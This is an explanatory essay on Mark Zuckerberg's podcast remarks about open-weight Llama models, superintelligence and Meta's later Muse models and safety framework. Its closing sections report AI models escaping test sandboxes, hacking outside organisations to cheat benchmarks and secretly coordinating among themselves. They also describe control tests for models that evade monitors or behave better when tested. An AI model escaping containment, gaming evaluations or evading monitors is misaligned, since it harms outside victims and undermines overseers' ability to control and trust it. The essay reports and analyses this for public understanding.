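# Mark Zuckerberg on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 2022–2023: open models, superintelligence and Meta's AI plans

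## The three interviews, and what Zuckerberg said about AI in 2022

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook and runs Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He is also Meta's controlling shareholder (Fortune, 2024), so his view can settle large questions there. He was still chief executive in August 2026, when *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) covered his latest ideas about AI. Lex Fridman, an MIT computer scientist who hosts a podcast of very long conversations, interviewed Zuckerberg three times between February 2022 and September 2023.

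The first interview is episode 267 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Mark Zuckerberg* (2022). It came out on 26 February 2022, according to *Zuckerberg Videos* in The Zuckerberg Files, a Marquette University archive of his public statements. The Information called it his first big interview since a historic drop in Meta's share price. It lasts a little over two hours and is mostly about the metaverse, Meta's name for shared digital worlds that people enter through headsets or glasses, and criticism of social media. In the podcast's chapter list, only the seven and a half minutes on translation are plainly about AI, though the subject also comes up elsewhere in the interview.

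Fridman's second interview with Zuckerberg, episode 383, followed on 8 June 2023 and runs for two hours and 47 minutes. By then AI was the main subject. Judging by the chapter times on the episode's page, the two men spent about an hour on Meta's models and products, the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and how soon machines might match people. The third interview, episode 398, dates from 28 September 2023 and runs for 72 minutes. The men were hundreds of miles apart and wore headsets, through which they saw each other as codec avatars, photorealistic moving models of their faces. They talked mostly about that technology, but also about chatbots and Meta's language models.

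### The terms

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text. By doing this repeatedly, it can write and answer questions. Training produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest model in the first version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, has 65 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model, and the company that made it has no practical way to take it back. One common alteration is fine-tuning, or training the finished model further to change how it behaves, which can make it refuse harmful requests or undo those refusals.

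An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Zuckerberg calls such models "open source", a term from software, where it means that programmers publish their code and let anyone use and change it for any purpose. The term fits models only loosely, because a company can publish a model's weights but keep the training data to itself and restrict use through the licence. In June 2023 Zuckerberg described the first Llama as a "limited open source release". It was not open source by the usual software standard, because Meta had meant it for researchers and did not allow companies to put it into products.

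Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across most fields. There is no agreed test for either, so when someone promises to reconsider a policy once AI gets "closer" to one of them, it is unclear when that promise would apply.

### How far to trust a friendly interview

These conversations are valuable mainly because they are long. Zuckerberg thinks aloud in them, starts sentences he doesn't finish, and sometimes admits that he hasn't made up his mind. In June 2023 he said he hadn't decided whether Meta should still publish its models as they approach superintelligence. He would probably have left that uncertainty out of a prepared speech.

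Fridman, though, is not a neutral interviewer. He calls Zuckerberg a friend at the end of episode 383. In episode 398 the two joke about having done jiu-jitsu together, and Fridman thanks him for releasing Llama 2, the second version of Meta's model. Fridman seldom asks a question a second time, but some of his questions are blunt. In 2022 he quoted a poll in which 54% of people viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably, and asked why some even hate him.

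The clearest case comes from June 2023, when Fridman suggested that building AGI might make Zuckerberg the most powerful man in the world and asked, "Do you worry that that power will corrupt you?" Zuckerberg replied that no small number of organisations should have such a system to themselves, and that open source would spread it more widely and make it safer. He didn't address whether power would corrupt him, and moments later he said he had not settled on open source for such a system. Fridman summed up the point about open source, then asked what year superintelligence would arrive.

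Two of the interviews were also released close to Meta publicity events. Episode 267 appeared three days after Inside the Lab, Meta's online event showcasing its AI research, and episode 398 came out in the same week as Connect, the company's yearly conference, when Meta was promoting a new headset and a set of chatbots. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what Zuckerberg was willing to say in public on a given date and how he reasoned when he had time, but much weaker evidence that his claims about Meta's safety work or its lead over rivals were true.

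Quotations also need care because the transcripts contain errors. People typed the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Mark Zuckerberg* (episode 398), but it still has "Kodak" for "codec". Speech-recognition software produced the texts of the podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* of 2022 and *Mark Zuckerberg* of June 2023, which contain more errors, such as "touring test" for "Turing test". Short, clear phrases from these two are safe to quote, but passages that depend on a single odd word are not.

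### The supercomputer and translation

In February 2022, Fridman brought up Meta's hardware. A month earlier, in *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022), Meta had announced a new machine for AI research, which it hoped to use one day to train models with trillions of parameters. Fridman said the machine had 6,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculating in modern AI, and would grow to 16,000. Meta engineers quoted in insideHPC's *Meta Announces AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) gave the exact starting figure as 6,080. The company expected to finish in mid-2022, but Meta (2023) announced the full 16,000 in May of the following year.

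Fridman asked what the supercomputer could do for translation, giving the example of a conversation between himself and Vladimir Putin, each of whom speaks some of the other's language. Zuckerberg said Meta would use the supercomputer to train the translation model, not to run it. It could train the model on billions or trillions of examples in days or weeks, while a smaller cluster would need far longer. Most teams, he added, could not practically do this at all. In 2022 he presented the cost of training only as a reason to own a very large computer, but in 2023 he used it to argue for sharing models.

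Zuckerberg then forecast that Meta's systems, which could translate between about 100 languages, would handle about 300 "in the near term", from any language to any other. The obstacle was that many of the additional languages have little written material, so a model has to apply what it has learned from languages with more. He said that how far learning in one area generalises to another is one of the big questions in AI. The forecast soon proved partly right. The Zuckerberg Files' *Zuckerberg Transcripts* include a post of his from 6 July 2022 about a model that translates across 200 languages. In June 2023, Fridman praised a Meta model for handling more than 1,100 languages, but that model turned speech into text and text into speech rather than translating, so it doesn't count towards the 300.

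Zuckerberg also wanted a model that translates speech in one language directly into speech in another. Early systems transcribed the speech, translated the text, then read the translation aloud. He gave no reason for preferring the direct approach, but there are good ones. With separate steps, a mistake in one carries into the next, and written text loses the speaker's tone, which was much of what Fridman was asking about when he spoke of the "chemistry" between two people.

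Zuckerberg attributed the improvement in AI to self-supervised learning and the ability to put ever more computing power into training. In self-supervised learning, a model learns from raw data that people haven't labelled. For example, the trainers hide part of a sentence and the model has to guess what is missing, so the original text contains the answer. He said that together these two things made possible many things that used to be harder. This is a fair short description of how companies build large language models, and he gave it nine months before ChatGPT made them famous. The uses he had in mind were translation and the metaverse, and he did not mention a general chatbot as a possible result.

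### Why he tied AI to the metaverse

One of those uses was Builder Bot, which Meta had demonstrated at Inside the Lab that same week. A person inside a virtual world tells the program what to add, and the program adds it. Zuckerberg's examples were some trees "over there" and bottles of water on a picnic blanket. He saw this as a new kind of programming. When he writes code, he has to build it before he can see the result, but with Builder Bot people could change a world while standing in it. He still held the idea in June 2023, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people would describe the worlds they wanted and AI would write the code.

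He gave a smaller example from digital clothing. Someone might buy a shirt for a lifelike avatar, then appear elsewhere as a cartoon or a dragon. Designers won't make every garment in every style, so Zuckerberg wanted AI to redraw the shirt to suit the new body, much as existing programs could repaint a photograph in the style of Gauguin. He wanted this because people will pay more for a digital shirt that they can wear in many places.

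Zuckerberg's example of an assistant in glasses has held up best. He described a pair that would look more or less normal, place holograms in the wearer's view and, when switched on, see and hear what the wearer does. Unlike a phone, which has to be pointed at something to take it in, glasses would share the wearer's point of view, so he thought they would need a new kind of assistant that could help people make sense of what was in front of them. He acknowledged that the models did not exist yet and that Meta would need many advances to build them.

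At this point, Zuckerberg called the metaverse and AI "fundamentally interlinked" and said that each was enabling the other. He argued well that the metaverse needs AI. Without it, there would be no cheap way to fill the virtual worlds, no easy conversation across languages and no useful assistant in the glasses. He mostly left unexplained what the metaverse does for AI. One possible answer is that the glasses would give an AI system a stream of first-person sight and sound that no earlier device supplied, but he did not spell this out.

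### Fakes, moderation and security

The AI dangers discussed in 2022 were close to Meta's daily business. Fridman asked how anyone in the metaverse would know whether they were talking to a person or a bot. Zuckerberg considered impersonation one of the scariest problems, because someone who looked exactly like him could walk into a virtual meeting and the others would have no way to tell. He expected people to have to pass some biometric check before using their own lifelike avatar. He relied on AI to detect fake accounts by checking whether they behave as a person would. He preferred this to policing each statement, and expected to need it more in the metaverse, where talk is closer to a phone call than to a published post. He said Meta was years ahead of the rest of the industry in this area, but gave no figures to support the claim.

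Zuckerberg said AI could catch pornography and terrorist propaganda fairly easily, because examples of each tend to look alike. Bullying was hard to catch, since a cruel remark may mean something only to its target. Incitement to violence was also hard, because a system has to distinguish people calling for violence from people quoting such calls to condemn them, in a hundred languages. He was proud of a system that spots signs of suicidal intent and alerts local emergency services, and thought it had got help to people in thousands of cases. He said that as the technology for finding harmful content improved, the difficult questions became philosophical ones about where to draw the line, and he did not want one person making those decisions.

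Open source came up after Fridman asked what could protect people's data, because criminals had locked his home storage device with ransomware. Zuckerberg would not choose between keeping data in one place and spreading it out. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that a hacker who breaks into Meta's servers cannot read them, but everything then depends on the user's phone, and losing the phone can mean losing the messages. He also suggested, in a sentence he didn't quite finish, that centralised systems have the advantage in many cases, particularly when a serious company runs them, pays outsiders to find flaws and has its own teams attack its defences. But he said every system has holes and hiding them is a mistake. He thought many open source systems had become relatively more secure over time because people bring the flaws to light sooner.

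In June 2023 he applied that last remark to AI models, but in 2022 he was talking about ordinary software. He concluded only that a company should be open about its weaknesses and keep fixing them. He did not say that Meta should publish its code or its models, and the same answer contains a good case for leaving security to a large, well-funded company.

Neither man mentioned superintelligence, AGI or a threat from AI to humanity's survival in the two hours. They came closest when Fridman spoke of "a singularity moment for the Metaverse", meaning the time when people would have most of their meaningful experiences in virtual worlds.

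OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Between those releases, Meta gave researchers the first Llama model. When Zuckerberg returned to the podcast in June 2023, sixteen months after the 2022 interview, he spoke of "a qualitative breakthrough", and Fridman's first question about AI was how Meta had decided to release Llama.

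## The case for releasing Llama openly, and what Meta did next

Meta released the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, letting them download the weights and run the model themselves. Within days, someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

Zuckerberg was relaxed about this when he spoke to Fridman in June. He said Meta had held back from a commercial release because it still had questions about doing that responsibly. So many researchers had copies, he said, that the model "did leave the building". He thought the licence had still worked, since no reputable company was trying to put Llama into its products. But that only shows that the licence restrained companies with a reputation to lose, and it would not have restrained a fraudster.

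Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, took the leak more seriously. They wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June, two days before the episode came out (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In their letter (US Senate, 2023), they argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but Llama wrote it. They asked how Meta had vetted the researchers and whether it had any rule for when a model is too capable to release. They also granted much of the case for openness, including that outsiders can find and fix flaws and that open models keep a few companies from dominating the field.

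VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. He and Fridman must have recorded the interview at almost the same time, because they discuss the headset that Apple unveiled on 5 June. Neither mentions the letter when they talk about the leak.

### Zuckerberg's reasons

He began with hiring. Many of the best AI researchers want to be able to share their work, so Meta offers them that freedom along with the computing power of a very large company. This is a good argument for publishing research papers but a weaker one for publishing weights, because a researcher can describe a method in full while the employer keeps the trained model.

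He also expected Meta to benefit from outsiders' improvements. His precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its designs for servers and data centres. In April 2024, he told Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3, $10B models, Caesar Augustus, & 1 GW datacenters* that other companies had adopted the designs and suppliers had organised production around them. He said volumes then rose and prices fell, saving Meta billions of dollars.

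With Llama, the nearest equivalent was llama.cpp, a program that outside developers wrote to run the model on ordinary computers. Zuckerberg told Fridman that thanks to such work Meta could run its own versions with far less computing power. Much of the gain from such programs comes from storing each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, 65 billion weights need about 130 GB of memory, while Nvidia's best data-centre chips of the time held 80 GB each. At 4 bits per weight they need about 33 GB, which fits in a well-equipped laptop. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the program rounds every weight and the model's answers get slightly worse. The model also runs faster, because a computer must read all of its weights to produce each new piece of text. Where reading memory is the slowest step, a quarter of the data can mean up to four times the speed.

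These savings grow with Meta's spending. In 2024 Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, perhaps a hundred billion or more, so running models 10% more efficiently would be worth billions. Meta's rivals get the same improvements, but Zuckerberg could accept this because Meta made its money from apps. He told Fridman that Meta does not publish the core code of WhatsApp or Instagram. But he admitted to Patel that if the model itself became more of the product, publishing it would be "a trickier economic calculation".

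Zuckerberg argued that openness would make AI safer because people would find flaws sooner, as he had said of ordinary software in 2022. He also thought developers would learn to align their models faster if they worked in the open. By June 2023 he had some evidence from Llama. Groups outside Meta, including one at Berkeley, had tried different sets of examples for fine-tuning it, and Meta could borrow the best ideas. Fridman passed on a suggestion from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that the public might one day do the fine-tuning together, as volunteers write Wikipedia. Zuckerberg found the idea compelling but hadn't worked out how to run it.

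Zuckerberg's remaining argument was about the concentration of power. Training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, so few organisations could do it, and he did not want them to be the only ones with the technology. He returned to this when Fridman asked whether power would corrupt him, saying that "unipolar advances" and imbalances of power had led to "weird situations" in the past, but he gave no examples. He told Patel that someone who knew about security holes a year or two before everyone else could break into almost any system, and that a much stronger AI might give one government or company that kind of lead. He said he lay awake worrying about this more than about an AI system doing something bad.

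He had a business reason too. Apple had blocked features that Meta wanted to launch on phones, and he didn't want the owners of closed models to be able to do the same with AI.

This is his best argument, though publishing weights shares less power than it may seem. People who download a model can keep it for good, but they need computers to run it and far more to train a successor. Zuckerberg, as controlling shareholder, still decides whether Meta publishes its next model.

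### His conditions

In June 2023 Zuckerberg was confident about open release only for the models of the day. He said Llama was "an order of magnitude smaller" than the models of OpenAI and Google, though he noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew the size of GPT-4. He compared Llama to a database or a web server, a basic tool that people can do important things with, and said nobody would think it was anywhere near superintelligence. He said there would be a different debate closer to that point. He saw "a good chance" that openness would still be right then, but he had not decided.

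Size is a poor guide to what a model can do, and Zuckerberg partly acknowledged this when he said that Llama performed well for its size. Ten months later he told Patel that the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion. In less than a year, Meta had achieved similar ability with about a ninth of the parameters. A rule that allowed the release of any model below a certain size would therefore have allowed the release of increasingly capable models.

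Some of Zuckerberg's reasons for releasing Llama openly get stronger as models improve. The more a model can do, the worse it would be for one company to have it alone, and the more money outside improvements save. But releasing the weights also helps rivals more, and a flaw in the model becomes more useful to attackers as well as more urgent to fix. His reassurance that Llama was too weak to worry about stops applying as models become more capable.

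Zuckerberg's claims about safety are also in tension with his claims about power. In 2023 he thought openness was safe partly because Llama trailed the leading models. But an open model that trails far behind does little to check the company with the best one. To balance power in the way he described to Patel, Meta would have to publish a model close to the best in the world, and his 2023 reason for considering openness safe would not apply to that model.

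He told Fridman that people would have time to debate this and did not need to settle it in theory yet. That was reasonable in 2023, but publishing a model too early is irreversible, whereas a company that wrongly holds one back can still publish it a year later.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

When someone finds a security flaw in an open source web server, a programmer can read the faulty code, correct it and publish a new version. A bank that uses the server will install the new version because an attack would harm the bank.

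Little of this applies to weights. They are billions of numbers, and researchers can only partly explain what any group of them does, so people find faults mostly by testing the model. The usual fix is more training, which may also change other behaviour. Someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to install the safer version. Hawley and Blumenthal made a similar point in 2023, writing that companies can update centralised models in response to abuse, while a released model stays available to bad actors. People who hold the weights can also undo a model's safety training. When Patel raised this in 2024, Zuckerberg answered, "That's true," and said that some people acting in bad faith would try it.

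So the comparison works for faults that hurt the model's user, such as made-up facts in its answers, because the user wants them fixed. It fails for deliberate misuse, which worried the senators most.

Zuckerberg's best reply is that defenders will have AI too. He told Patel that someone with a weaker AI will have less success against a system protected by a stronger one. He pointed to Meta's long contest with governments that try to interfere in elections through its apps, in which both sides keep improving and he thought Meta was winning. Patel asked whether every danger works like this, suggesting biological weapons as a possible exception. Zuckerberg conceded that he didn't know. He said developers could try to keep certain knowledge out of a model's training, but a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk if nobody had other AI to counter the threat. His reply is therefore convincing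 for computer security, where defenders can fix many systems within days, but much less convincing where defence is slow.

A second reply is that other companies' weights are already on the internet, so a new release should be judged by how much it adds to them. The strength of this reply depends on how good the other open models are, and assessments of them have shifted. In the spring of 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, Patel described an impression that open models had fallen further behind closed ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick stood only 35th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Zuckerberg said such rankings were easy to game and that it had been a very good year for open models, including several besides Llama. By August 2026, Fortune (2026) described the open models of two Chinese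 companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier".

If that is right, Meta would prevent little misuse by keeping a comparable model to itself. Zuckerberg had also told Patel that a model with ties to a foreign government might write code containing hidden weaknesses, which that country's intelligence services could use later, and that this was a reason to want an American alternative. But this second reply covers only models no better than what people can already download, so it doesn't justify publishing one that is well ahead.

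Some critics reject the choice between open and closed superintelligence. After Zuckerberg set out his latest views in August 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He called for governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development and for companies to build controllable tools instead. He doesn't want companies to build superintelligence at all, so publishing the weights would not answer his objection.

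### From Llama 2 to the closed Muse Spark

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, about six weeks after the interview, and this time companies could use the model in products. The main exception was that businesses with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that he wanted a share of the revenue when large cloud companies resold the model. By 2025, as Patel pointed out, developers also had to put "built with Llama" on their applications, and any model they trained with Llama had to have a name beginning with "Llama". Zuckerberg didn't think the terms were onerous. He said that a company that spends billions on a model can reasonably ask firms of its own size to talk to it first, and that the complaints came mostly from "open-source purists". His point about the expense is fair, but the purists are right that these terms are not open source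 in the usual sense.

In September 2023 Zuckerberg told Fridman that the value of opening Llama 2 was "significantly greater than the risks in my view". He said that Meta had assessed the risks rigorously and done red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But his evidence was that downloads and use had exceeded his expectations, which shows demand for the model rather than its safety. He hoped to open the next version too, after a similar debate and more testing.

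Zuckerberg gave Patel clearer conditions for release in April 2024. He was strongly inclined to publish but had not committed to releasing everything, and he would hold a model back if "some qualitative change" in its abilities made release irresponsible. Asked what would count, he said it depended less on what a model did than on what Meta could not mitigate afterwards. That is a sensible test for a product on Meta's own servers, but it is much harder for open weights to pass because other people can remove the mitigations.

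Patel wanted Meta to write down in advance what would stop it from releasing a model, as other AI companies had. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" on existential risk, then said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud. Patel also asked whether he would publish a model that had cost $10 billion if it were completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," he said. That is the most useful sentence in either Patel interview for predicting what Meta did later, because it makes openness depend on Meta's interests as well as on safety.

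He sounded much less conditional that July. *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Zuckerberg, 2024) presented Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, as "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Meta could no longer say that its open models were far behind the leaders. In the same letter, which Fortune (2025) quoted, he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future".

In the spring of 2025 Zuckerberg told Patel he worried that other companies might be publishing models only to compete with Meta, and might stop if Meta did. He said they had "already showed their revealed preference" by keeping their models closed until Llama came along. He gave Android, Google's phone software, as an example of an open project that had become increasingly closed.

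Then in July 2025 he published a memo about superintelligence, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). He had already told both Fridman and Patel that he might not publish everything, so this was not strictly a reversal, but he had voiced that caution in long interviews and was now putting it in a prepared statement.

Nine months later Meta kept a major new model, Muse Spark, closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models. Developers who had built on Llama were concerned, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By the standard Zuckerberg had applied to his rivals, Meta had revealed its own preference. The most likely explanation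 is the exception he had described to Patel in 2024. Meta had begun to offer developers access to Muse Spark through a paid service, the Meta Model API, so the model was becoming a product.

### What Meta offers in 2026

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Meta describes it as "built for local agents", meaning assistants that run on the user's own machine. The model is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

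Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model only five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Zuckerberg worded this carefully, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the same model. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion used at a time. The model runs on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, which means ten bits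 or fewer per weight. The licence is Meta's own, and its "limited commercial terms" let many developers, though apparently not all, use the model for free.

Three days earlier, Meta had released Muse Wonder, which it rates as more capable than Muse Spark Open. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open as the second open-weight model in the Muse series, after Glimmer, so Wonder was still closed as of mid-October. Meta had therefore released the weights of a model less capable than its best, much as Zuckerberg had described the first Llama as behind the frontier.

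Meta's stated reasons are close to those Zuckerberg gave Fridman. It says it wants everyone to have access to advanced models and be free to run them anywhere, including at home, and that open releases help safety work across the field. Competition with China is now a larger part of the case, and Zuckerberg has asked Washington to support American open models. Patience, an industry analyst, sees a commercial motive and thinks Meta is using open models to reach people through hardware it doesn't control. These motives are compatible, and Zuckerberg never claimed that Meta was releasing its models out of charity.

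Meta has also moved towards the written rules that Patel asked for. In August, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said that an independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models meet them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and says the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework for the most severe risks. When Meta published the weights, it had released a model card with detailed results but not the full evaluation report, which it said would follow soon. Outside experts would therefore read the full report only after Meta could no longer recall the weights.

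## Superintelligence, autonomy and the dangers he put first

When Fridman asked about the dangers of AI in June 2023, Zuckerberg began with the ones Meta was already fighting. He described about 18 categories of harmful content, such as terrorist propaganda and child exploitation, and said Meta had built specific systems to detect them, which classify posts but don't write anything. He expected generative AI to challenge these systems, but thought Meta could keep up if it had enough computing power and stayed among the leaders in AI.

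Zuckerberg was more confident about catching people who post racist abuse than about catching governments that run networks of fake accounts, because the governments keep adapting while people who post abuse don't get much better at hiding it. Even so, he guessed that such harms would be "most of the challenge around AI" for the foreseeable future. He called claims about existential risk, the risk that AI kills humanity or permanently ruins its future, "very hard things to disprove one way or another".

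An hour later Fridman asked whether Zuckerberg shared the fears of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s. Zuckerberg said he had spent quite a bit of time thinking about the question, as you have to when serious people raise so grave a concern about your own work. He had concluded that Meta's models were still far from the systems those people feared. He worried that too much attention to "tail risk" would leave companies less prepared for fraud and scams, which were almost certain to get worse.

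That order of priorities is reasonable for someone whose apps carry scams every day. It is weaker as a general ranking of dangers, because a small chance of human extinction may deserve more attention than a near-certain rise in fraud. A company of Meta's size can also assign different people to each problem. Zuckerberg's ranking was provisional, since he expected "novel risks and issues" once AI came a couple of steps closer to superintelligence.

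Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was blunter the following month, just after the release of Llama 2. He told the BBC that many warnings about existential risk concerned models that did not exist yet (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models...*). He compared existing models to giant auto-fill tools with "no innate autonomous intelligence at all".

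### The next best alternative

Fridman pointed out that someone could ask a language model how to set up fake accounts that Meta wouldn't detect. Zuckerberg answered that Meta trains its models not to help people commit crimes, but that this training would never work perfectly. His standard was that a model should not make it easier to do something bad than "the next best alternative". He said people can already find the information with search engines. He compared this with Meta's experience of fake accounts, where the people running them go elsewhere once Meta makes the operation expensive enough.

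The standard is sensible in one respect, because a model that refused to discuss any dangerous information found on Google would be of little use. But while Meta can protect its apps by driving attackers elsewhere, attackers who download a model can take it with them. A search engine only gives a scammer information, whereas a model can also do work such as writing to thousands of victims for weeks. A fair comparison has to include the labour this saves.

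Another difficulty is that the best available model keeps improving. If each new model only has to be no more helpful to criminals than that one, a series of small steps could make crime much easier without any single release failing the test. Meta has since dealt with this problem, at least on paper, in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2026. The framework uses what people could do without general-purpose AI as the baseline. Its list of catastrophic outcomes includes scams on a huge scale, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the harms that Zuckerberg put first remain prominent.

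### The neocortex and the virus

Zuckerberg's most original argument in the three interviews was that people who discuss AI safety confuse intelligence with autonomy, by which he meant a system's ability to pursue goals and make decisions on its own. Clegg made roughly this mistake when he described the feared systems as superintelligent and autonomous, as though one came with the other.

Zuckerberg began with the human brain. He said the neocortex, its large outer layer, does the thinking, but "it's not really calling the shots". An older, simpler part of the brain supplies basic impulses, and the neocortex predicts and reasons to satisfy them. So a powerful reasoner can serve something much less intelligent. An AI system might likewise be far more intelligent than a neocortex and still act as an extension of it, with people supplying the aims.

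He then gave the opposite case of a virus, biological or computer, which has almost no intelligence but spreads by itself and does great harm. He concluded that intelligence and autonomy are "somewhat separable". In his view, policymakers should welcome intelligent systems, which could improve people's lives and raise productivity, and focus on governing autonomy before anyone builds systems that can make many decisions on their own, or gives them goals. He acknowledged that how to do this was still a research problem.

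The virus example works, and it usefully corrects the idea that only a very clever machine could be dangerous. The brain example is less reassuring. The neocortex and the older brain share one body, so they live or die together, which isn't true of an AI system and its owner. Parts of the neocortex also help make decisions and restrain impulses. And a human being, who combines simple impulses with a powerful ability to reason, is autonomous and can do far more damage than an animal with the same impulses and less ability to plan.

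Yudkowsky had put the opposing case in an essay for Time magazine that March. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that nobody knew how to make such an AI care about people, and that one that was merely indifferent to them would kill them if it had other uses for the matter they are made of. He asked readers to picture an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people and starts out confined to computers. He thought it would not stay confined for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed instructions.

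On this view, giving a system only modest goals offers little protection, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, and a sufficiently capable planner will discover this. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can keep a very intelligent system to the limited role that Zuckerberg gave the neocortex.

### Agents and open weights

Companies have a commercial reason to give AI systems goals, because customers want software that gets things done. In the same interview, for example, Zuckerberg said he wanted creators and businesses to have agents that act on their behalf, and he imagined advertisers who would just "give an objective to the system". In 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said of the coding agent he wanted at Meta that "you give it a goal" and it runs tests, finds problems and improves the code. In September 2026 he announced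 Muse, a personal agent that "understands your goals and works 24/7" (quoted in The National, 2026).

Zuckerberg had asked for rules on autonomy rather than a ban, and Muse has some. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each person decides how much access the agent gets. But in 2023 he wanted the governance to come before the goals, and Meta launched Muse only about a month after news that another of its models had broken into an outside organisation during a test.

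That was one of several such incidents in the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, as Osmonbekov reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab...* (2026). Before the breach, the models had used an internal message board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations.

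The OpenAI case fits a long-standing worry about training. Developers reward a model for results they can measure, and it may learn to pursue the measurement instead of what they wanted. Here the models pursued a good score and attacked another company to get one. The incidents don't show that the models had formed lasting ambitions, since the companies were testing how well they could hack. But they do weaken Zuckerberg's separation of intelligence from autonomy, because how far a system can go with a given amount of autonomy depends on how intelligent it is. A much less capable model, given the same task and the same faulty environment, would probably have failed to carry out the attack.

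Open weights make autonomy even harder to govern. To turn a downloaded model into an agent, a programmer writes a loop that gives the model a goal, prompts it for an action, carries out the action, feeds back the result and repeats. This takes little code, and the company that published the weights can't control it. A government could try to police what people run on their own computers, which is hardly practical, or restrict which weights companies publish, which would limit the openness Zuckerberg wants. He didn't discuss this conflict in 2023, although he returned to open source in answering Fridman's next question. Three years later, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer specifically for agents that run on people's own machines.

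His later reply to Patel, that defenders will have AI too, leaves open who would govern the defenders' agents.

### What Meta's framework requires

Meta added loss of control to its safety framework in April 2026. It defines this as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" an AI system that could have a large effect on the world. Meta tests for two ways this might begin. Its staff might become unable to judge a model's safety before release, for instance because the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, or unable to monitor it in use, because it disables the monitors or learns to evade them.

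The tests have two stages. The first has checkpoints such as consistently completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, and carrying out a second, conflicting task while still doing the main one well. A model that reaches any checkpoint goes on to harder tests, such as doing the work of one of Meta's senior research engineers or getting past a monitoring system unnoticed. By late 2026 the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the two-hour checkpoint no longer keeps them from the harder tests.

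Meta also measures how a model tends to behave. Its example thresholds are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. Meta calls these figures illustrative, but they are loose for a system meant to stay under human control.

If a model could contribute substantially to one of these scenarios, Meta must reduce the risk before releasing it, and in the most serious cases before developing it further. The previous version had a higher threshold, since a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but the rule was then stricter, either "Stop" or, at the level below, "Do not release". Meta can now go ahead at both levels if it can show that its safeguards work. The same standards apply to open and closed models, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and for open weights Meta has to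 consider attackers who retrain the model.

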